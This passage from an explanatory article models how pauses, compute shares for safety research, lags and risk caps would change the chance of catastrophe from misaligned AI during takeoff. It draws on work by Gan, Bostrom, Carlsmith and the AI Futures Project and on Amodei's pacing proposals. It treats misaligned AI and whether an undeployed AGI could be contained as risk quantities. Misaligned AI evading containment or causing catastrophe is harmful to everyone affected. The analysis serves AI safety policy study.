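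| Use of computing power | Risk |
|---|---|
| During the pause, companies stop dedicated safety research and serve customers | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5 percent share | 40% |
| During the pause, safety research also gets capability research's share | 15% |
| Safety research gets everything during the pause, and everything that development can spare afterwards | 2% |

In the last case, the company's computing power quadruples during the year of waiting. The company can then go through takeoff at the original speed with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Its customers get nothing for 30 months, so a company would be unlikely to choose this on its own initiative.

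### Extra years before takeoff

Gan's model starts with AI that can automate coding, so it leaves out most of the period that the usual argument about short timelines is about. To include the earlier years, we can assume that a month of research before takeoff yields a tenth as much as a month at its start, which is roughly Christiano's guess about the value of early safety work. We can also assume that AI in those years is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The calculation below uses Gan's numbers to illustrate this extension, but it is not one of Gan's results.

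| Extra research time | Knowledge retained | Later hazard multiplied by | Cumulative hazard | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1.386 | 75% |
| One year before takeoff | All | 0.902 | 1.250 | 71% |
| Ten years before takeoff | All | 0.356 | 0.493 | 39% |
| Ten years before takeoff | Half | 0.597 | 0.827 | 56% |
| One year at the start of takeoff | All | 0.356 | 0.511 | 40% |

An extra year lowers the risk much more at the start of takeoff (by 35 points) than before it (by about four). But the date of AGI still matters a good deal, because ten extra years before takeoff lower the risk by 36 points, or by 19 if half of the knowledge is lost.

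With full retention, risk falls by between three and four percentage points in each of the ten years. This progress is nearly as steady as McAleese assumed, but more than three times as fast.

The result depends heavily on the factor of ten. If early research were worth a five-hundredth as much, as in the favourable version of the worked example, ten years would lower the risk only from 75 to 74 percent, and the date of AGI would hardly matter. If it were worth a third as much, as when human judgement takes a third of researchers' time, ten years would lower the risk to 4 percent. The 4 percent figure is hard to believe, because researchers would probably run out of easy problems long before then. The calculation also ignores serial time, which would make the early years more valuable if some research cannot be hurried.

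The same arithmetic applies to Carlsmith's doubt about saving restraint for later. A three-month pause before takeoff would directly lower the risk by about 0.9 percentage points. If it also made a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff three points more likely, that would lower the risk by about one more point. A backlash that made the longer pause three points less likely would cancel the direct benefit. The effect of a short early pause on later politics may easily outweigh the research people do during it.

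### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom places the best time to pause later than Gan does. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he argues that it would often be best to reach AGI quickly and then wait briefly before deploying it fully. He expects the rate of safety progress to change in stages:

- Until AGI is available, progress is moderate, because researchers can study only its predecessors.
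- For the first weeks or months afterwards, it is very fast. Researchers finally have the real system, and the system can help them.
- It stays fast for about another year, returns to roughly its old rate for several years, and then becomes very slow.

With this pattern, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. If people can also change when AGI arrives, bringing it forward is sometimes best. In one example, AGI would by default become available after five years, but the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

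Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and could live for about 1,400 with help from an aligned superintelligence. About 2.5 percent of them die in each year of waiting and miss that chance. Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people when their whole future is at stake. He also puts the yearly death rate at 0.75 percent, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 percent. On his figures, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. He thinks that is easy for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

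Bostrom's main calculations also treat an AGI that nobody has deployed as safe to study. In one variation he doubles the ordinary death rate during the pause, in case near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous, and this shortens the best pauses only slightly. Gan, by contrast, assumes that standing still at the end of takeoff carries a hazard of 0.60 a month, or about a 45 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. Whether to pause after building an AGI or well before therefore depends heavily on whether a company could contain it.

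Hurrying also relies on the later pause happening. In the extended version of Gan's numbers, an extra year before takeoff raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 60 to 63 percent if the company is sure to pause for 12 months at the start of takeoff, and from 25 to 29 percent if it never pauses. People who give up early years because they expect a later pause therefore lose more if the pause never comes.

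### Proposals that add time during takeoff

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow AI development:

1. *A temporary pause.* Companies stop improving their best models, for example because the law makes them use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. *Minimum shares.* Companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research. They publish nearly all of that research, so that they gain little by passing off capability research as safety work.
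3. *A lag.* Companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. *A cap on risk.* Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company, and the government limits it to, say, 1 percent a month.

The group sees the pause as a stopgap and would choose either the minimum shares or the lag, not both. It thinks a good cap would be best but would take the longest to prepare, and a hostile or incompetent government could abuse it.

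These rules add time at different points. Minimum shares add most of it while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have most of the slowdown late in takeoff, when AI is more dangerous but also more useful for alignment. A lag adds more time at that stage, because it slows progress most when the newest models are far better than those from nine months earlier.

Gan tested versions of these rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, each time adjusting them to use about a year of the country's lead. Minimum shares always lowered the risk, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The lag's effect ranged from a 12-point increase to a 36-point decrease, and the cap's from a 24-point increase to a 74-point decrease. Adding time late is therefore riskier if nobody knows how well safety research will go.

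Delay late in takeoff reduces risk more if research becomes more productive as AI improves, or if the danger continues after takeoff. The second condition seems likely. Gan's main scenario includes no hazard after AI outdoes top experts, although superintelligence may still lie ahead. Knowledge gained late in takeoff would also help with that later danger, so the AI Futures Project has a better case for late delay than Gan's main scenario suggests.

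A strict cap also takes time to meet. In Gan's scenario, without any safety research, the last model of takeoff would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Bringing it under the cap takes at least 17.2 months, even with every chip used for safety research. An 18-month takeoff and a one-year lead allow 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both meet the cap and stay ahead of the rival.

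Amodei wants more time between one generation of AI and the next. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

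Research continues during a wait of this kind because the company can still use its previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. If all of that time came at the start of Gan's takeoff, with safety research at its usual rate, four months would lower the risk from 75 to 62 percent, and 37 days would lower it to 71 percent. Even Anthropic's short wait would then reduce risk about as much as an extra year before takeoff. In practice the delay would be split up, and some of it would come too late to reduce risk as much.

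Critics think 14 days is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. The AI Futures Project's reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the group wants an international agreement to follow an immediate pause. In August, its members still disagreed about whether aggressive slowing should begin at once.

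An international pause may not last long enough either. Carlsmith notes that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's chips could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Gan (2026) adds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that both countries' stocks of chips keep growing during a pause, so each has less and less time to respond if the other cheats. In Gan's example, both sides have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The AI Futures Project's plan calls for a five-year pause.

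If an agreement can hold for only two or three years, starting it too early could waste much of it. But if AI is about to automate coding, a pause now would freeze AI at a point where it is nearly as useful for alignment as it would be at the start of takeoff. Pausing a few months too early would then lose little, while a year's pause that began in month 15 of Gan's takeoff would still leave a 67 percent risk.
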